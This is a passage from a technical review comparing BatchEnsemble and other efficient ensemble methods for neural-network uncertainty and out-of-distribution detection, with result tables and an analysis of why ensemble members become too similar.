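Laurent and colleagues trained all four methods on CIFAR-10 and tested whether MSP could detect SVHN house numbers. Every ensemble had four members, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives the number of weights (in millions) and multiply-add operations (in billions) for ResNet-18, then the AUROC (in percent) for three networks.

| Method | Weights | Arithmetic | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
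| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 11.2 | 0.56 | 89.7 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.2 | 2.22 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| MIMO | 11.2 | 0.56 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Masksembles | 11.2 | 2.22 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 8.2 | 0.48 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 96.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.7 | 2.22 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 96.0 |

Packed-Ensembles matched or slightly beat the deep ensemble on all three networks. With ResNet-18 the two had the same AUROC, but the deep ensemble had a better FPR@95 (18.0% versus 23.2%). Masksembles clearly beat a single network only with the Wide ResNet, where its accuracy on familiar images fell from 95.4% to 94.0%. BatchEnsemble was worse than a single network in every column.

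The MIMO results may understate what the method can do. Laurent and colleagues list them with ρ = 1. In Havasi and colleagues' notation, ρ is the probability that the members receive the same image during training. If ρ means the same here, the members always saw the same image, which removes the reason for them to become independent.

SVHN is a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, so these results do not show how well the methods detect near-OOD images. Differences of about a point are also uncertain, because AUROC on SVHN varies considerably between training runs.

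### The dispute over BatchEnsemble

Wen and colleagues described BatchEnsemble's accuracy and uncertainty as competitive with those of ordinary ensembles. They compared four-member ensembles of a ResNet-32 with four times the usual number of filters:

| Measure (%) | One network | BatchEnsemble | Four separate networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
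| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the accuracy gain of separate networks on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. The evidence on new classes is much weaker. Wen and colleagues showed that BatchEnsemble made networks trained on CIFAR-10 less confident on CIFAR-100 images, but they reported histograms of entropy and no AUROC.

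Zamyatin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with four-member ensembles of ResNet-18. They measured disagreement by mutual information and used MSP as the OOD score:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC on SVHN (%) | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 94.1 | 89.3 | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 88.8 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
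| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 88.4 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 92.4 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, even on SVHN's images of house numbers. Its AUROC was about the same as a single network's, as it was in Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. But disagreement alone does not explain the ranking, because Monte Carlo dropout showed 12 times as much disagreement as BatchEnsemble on SVHN and detected the images no better.

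Zamyatin and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler network, a perceptron with three hidden layers trained on MNIST digits. BatchEnsemble's members again made nearly identical predictions on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 1, while the weights of separate networks had little in common.

They also argue mathematically that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the sets of weights open to separate networks. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix entry by entry by another's always gives a matrix of rank 1, which almost never happens with two freely chosen matrices. This is true, but it does not show that the members must behave alike. In the earlier example, reversing a few signs changed the output from (4, 6) to (−2, −2), and MIMO's members disagree even though they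 share a network.

In a convolutional layer, BatchEnsemble usually rescales whole channels, so every member's filters keep the same shape. Zamyatin and colleagues let each member change the filters' shape as well. Disagreement on SVHN rose from 0.010 to 0.043 and the AUROC from 88.8% to 91.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1%. The gain in AUROC is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either result.

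### Industrial parts

The most favourable results for BatchEnsemble on images come from Thuy and Benoit, whose comparison on synthetic images of industrial parts also covered snapshot ensembles. The costs are relative to one network:

| Method | Members | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights | Accuracy on known parts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 98.5 |
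| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 | 98.7 |
| MIMO | 3 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 | 96.6 |

BatchEnsemble also did better than the deep ensemble on the mixture of known and unknown parts. After uncertain predictions were removed, more of its remaining predictions were correct at every threshold. The members of both ensembles disagreed strongly about unknown parts and very little about known ones.

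MIMO did about as well as the deep ensemble on the mixture, and better when only the most certain predictions were kept. However, it classified known parts less accurately than a single network, which reached 97.7%. MIMO's three members shared a LeNet-5, a small network with about 81,000 weights, which may not have had enough capacity for all three.

The number of members mattered more for unknown parts than for known ones. Reducing BatchEnsemble or the deep ensemble from eight members to four barely changed their accuracy on known parts, but it lowered the accuracy of their most certain predictions on the mixture by 5 to 8 percentage points.

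Thuy and Benoit also propose Diversity Quality, a single score for an ensemble's disagreement. If the members disagree with the ensemble's prediction on a share a of known images and a share b of unknown ones, the score is the harmonic mean of 1 − a and b. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, it is 0.66. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble scored highest. The score does not measure detection directly, because it ignores the members' own uncertainty.

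### Tables and time series

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested ten-member ensembles on data other than images: five tables, on subjects such as income, house prices and breast cancer, and two time series. For the time series, they built BatchEnsemble into a recurrent network, which reads the values one after another.

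BatchEnsemble was generally about as good as the deep ensemble in accuracy, log loss and calibration. It made the most accurate forecasts on both time series, using about a fifth as many weights as the deep ensemble. On the California housing data, it used about a quarter as many.

To test unfamiliar inputs, Blørstad and colleagues chose two influential features in each table and removed the rows with the lowest and highest 2.5% of values from the training data. They then put these rows in the test set. For house prices, each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's total variance is

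total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The second term measures disagreement. The table gives the results for California housing, with prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Disagreement, ordinary test | Disagreement, shifted test | Total variance, shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
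| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 |

On unfamiliar houses, disagreement rose by 0.072 in BatchEnsemble and by 0.385 in the deep ensemble, more than five times as much. The two methods had equal accuracy and similar log loss, so those metrics did not reveal this difference.

Both ensembles overestimated their error on the shifted test. Each had a root mean squared error of about 0.18, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.03, but their average variances were 0.111 and 0.417. The deep ensemble's variance was further off, so the larger rise did not make the estimate more accurate. A single network underestimated its error, with a root mean squared error of about 0.54, a mean squared error of about 0.29, and a variance of only 0.044.

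The deep ensemble's exaggerated reaction could help a detector, which needs scores that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. But averages can't show whether it would, because a few extreme houses could account for most of the rise. Blørstad and colleagues did not report an AUROC for detection.

Results on the other tables are mixed. On Phoneme, a set of speech sounds, disagreement rose by 0.017 in BatchEnsemble and 0.010 in the deep ensemble. On breast cancer data, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but the shift barely changed how much they disagreed.

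### What could reconcile the findings

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for at least 250 epochs instead of 75. Network size is a doubtful explanation. A standard ResNet-32 is so narrow that even with four times as many filters it is no wider than a ResNet-18. BatchEnsemble failed to improve detection with the much larger Wide ResNet in Laurent and colleagues' tests, and it succeeded with the tiny LeNet-5 on industrial parts. Longer training remains a possible cause.

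Blørstad and colleagues suggest that members struggle to differ in convolutional networks because each filter applies the same weights across the whole image. In a test with a ten-layer perceptron, BatchEnsemble worked best when every layer had its own vectors for each member, which suggests that members need many places to differ. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, but Zamyatin and colleagues trained a perceptron on MNIST, and Blørstad and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not cover the MNIST result.

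The vectors' starting values fit the pattern better. Wen and colleagues, Thuy and Benoit, and Blørstad and colleagues all favoured random signs, where each entry starts as +1 or −1. Zamyatin and colleagues drew each entry from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about 2% of the entries were negative.

With random signs, the products of two members' entries average 0, so the members' weight matrices start with an expected cosine similarity of about 0. With the normal distribution, the products average 1 and the squares average 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Each weight depends on one entry from each of the two vectors, so the ratio of these averages is squared, and the similarity starts at about (1/1.25)² = 0.64.

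The starting values also affect what happens during training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the near-identical members to changes that are small compared with the shared weights and to a shared gradient that overwhelms them. The gradient for the shared matrix adds up contributions from all the members:

∂L/∂W = Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂Wᵢ) ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss of member i and L is the sum of these losses. If nearly all the vectors' entries are positive, raising a positive shared weight raises the corresponding weight in nearly every member, so training moves the members in the same direction. If the signs are random, raising the shared weight raises the corresponding weight in about half of the members and lowers it in the others.

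Random signs are also harder for training to undo. For two members with opposite signs in an entry to become alike, one member's entry has to pass through zero, where that member temporarily loses an input or output of the layer. Entries that start near 1 can become alike without crossing zero. In the MNIST test, the members' similarity evidently rose during training from an expected 0.64 to about 1. Thuy and Benoit also trained the vectors at about 0.4 times the learning rate of the shared weights, which would help preserve the differences.

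This explanation is a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways. The best test would be to train the same network on the same data and change only the starting vectors. Laurent and colleagues' poor results for BatchEnsemble do not independently support Zamyatin and colleagues' findings, because both studies used the same software library and may have started the vectors the same way.

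The amount of training data may also matter. Wen and colleagues trained on different shares of CIFAR-10 and found that BatchEnsemble's members became as varied as separate networks when data were scarce. With a tenth of the images, a single network was 69.4% accurate, while BatchEnsemble and an ensemble of four separate networks both reached 76.8%. With all the images, BatchEnsemble achieved less than half of the separate networks' gain over a single network. Wen and colleagues suggest that weights stay closer to their starting values when there are few training images, so initial differences survive. Thuy and Benoit had only 5,100 training images, and most of Blørstad and colleagues' datasets were smaller still.

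The studies also differ greatly in the share of BatchEnsemble's weights that belong to single members. This share was more than 60% in the California housing networks but less than 1% in Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18. A small share can still bring some benefit. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, the members' vectors made up about 0.3% of a Wide ResNet's weights, and BatchEnsemble raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.8% to 81.5%.

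### Random vectors

Another remedy for members that are too similar is to learn a probability distribution over each member's vectors instead of fixed values. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, while keeping the shared matrices. Each prediction uses vectors drawn at random from these distributions.

They argue that members with fixed vectors can settle in the same valley of the loss landscape and make nearly identical predictions, whereas a distribution over vectors can cover the width of the valley. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, members with random vectors disagreed more than BatchEnsemble's members did, at the same or better accuracy.

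The table gives accuracy in percent for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The random vectors came from Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values more often than normal distributions do.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 79.8 | 51.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Random vectors | 82.4 | 57.8 |
| Four separate networks | 82.7 | 54.1 |

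Random vectors came close to separate networks on ordinary images and beat them on corrupted ones, with about a quarter of the weights. They had an advantage in this comparison, because Dusenberry and colleagues drew four sets of Cauchy vectors for each of the four members, so each prediction took 16 passes, compared with four for the separate networks. With normal distributions and one draw per member, accuracy was 81.3% on ordinary images and 53.8% on corrupted ones, slightly below BatchEnsemble on both, although calibration was much better.

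Dusenberry and colleagues also compared training on the average of the members' losses with training on the loss of their averaged prediction. The average of the losses gave better results on test images, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments with separate networks. So even members that share almost all their weights seem to benefit from being trained to classify every image well individually.
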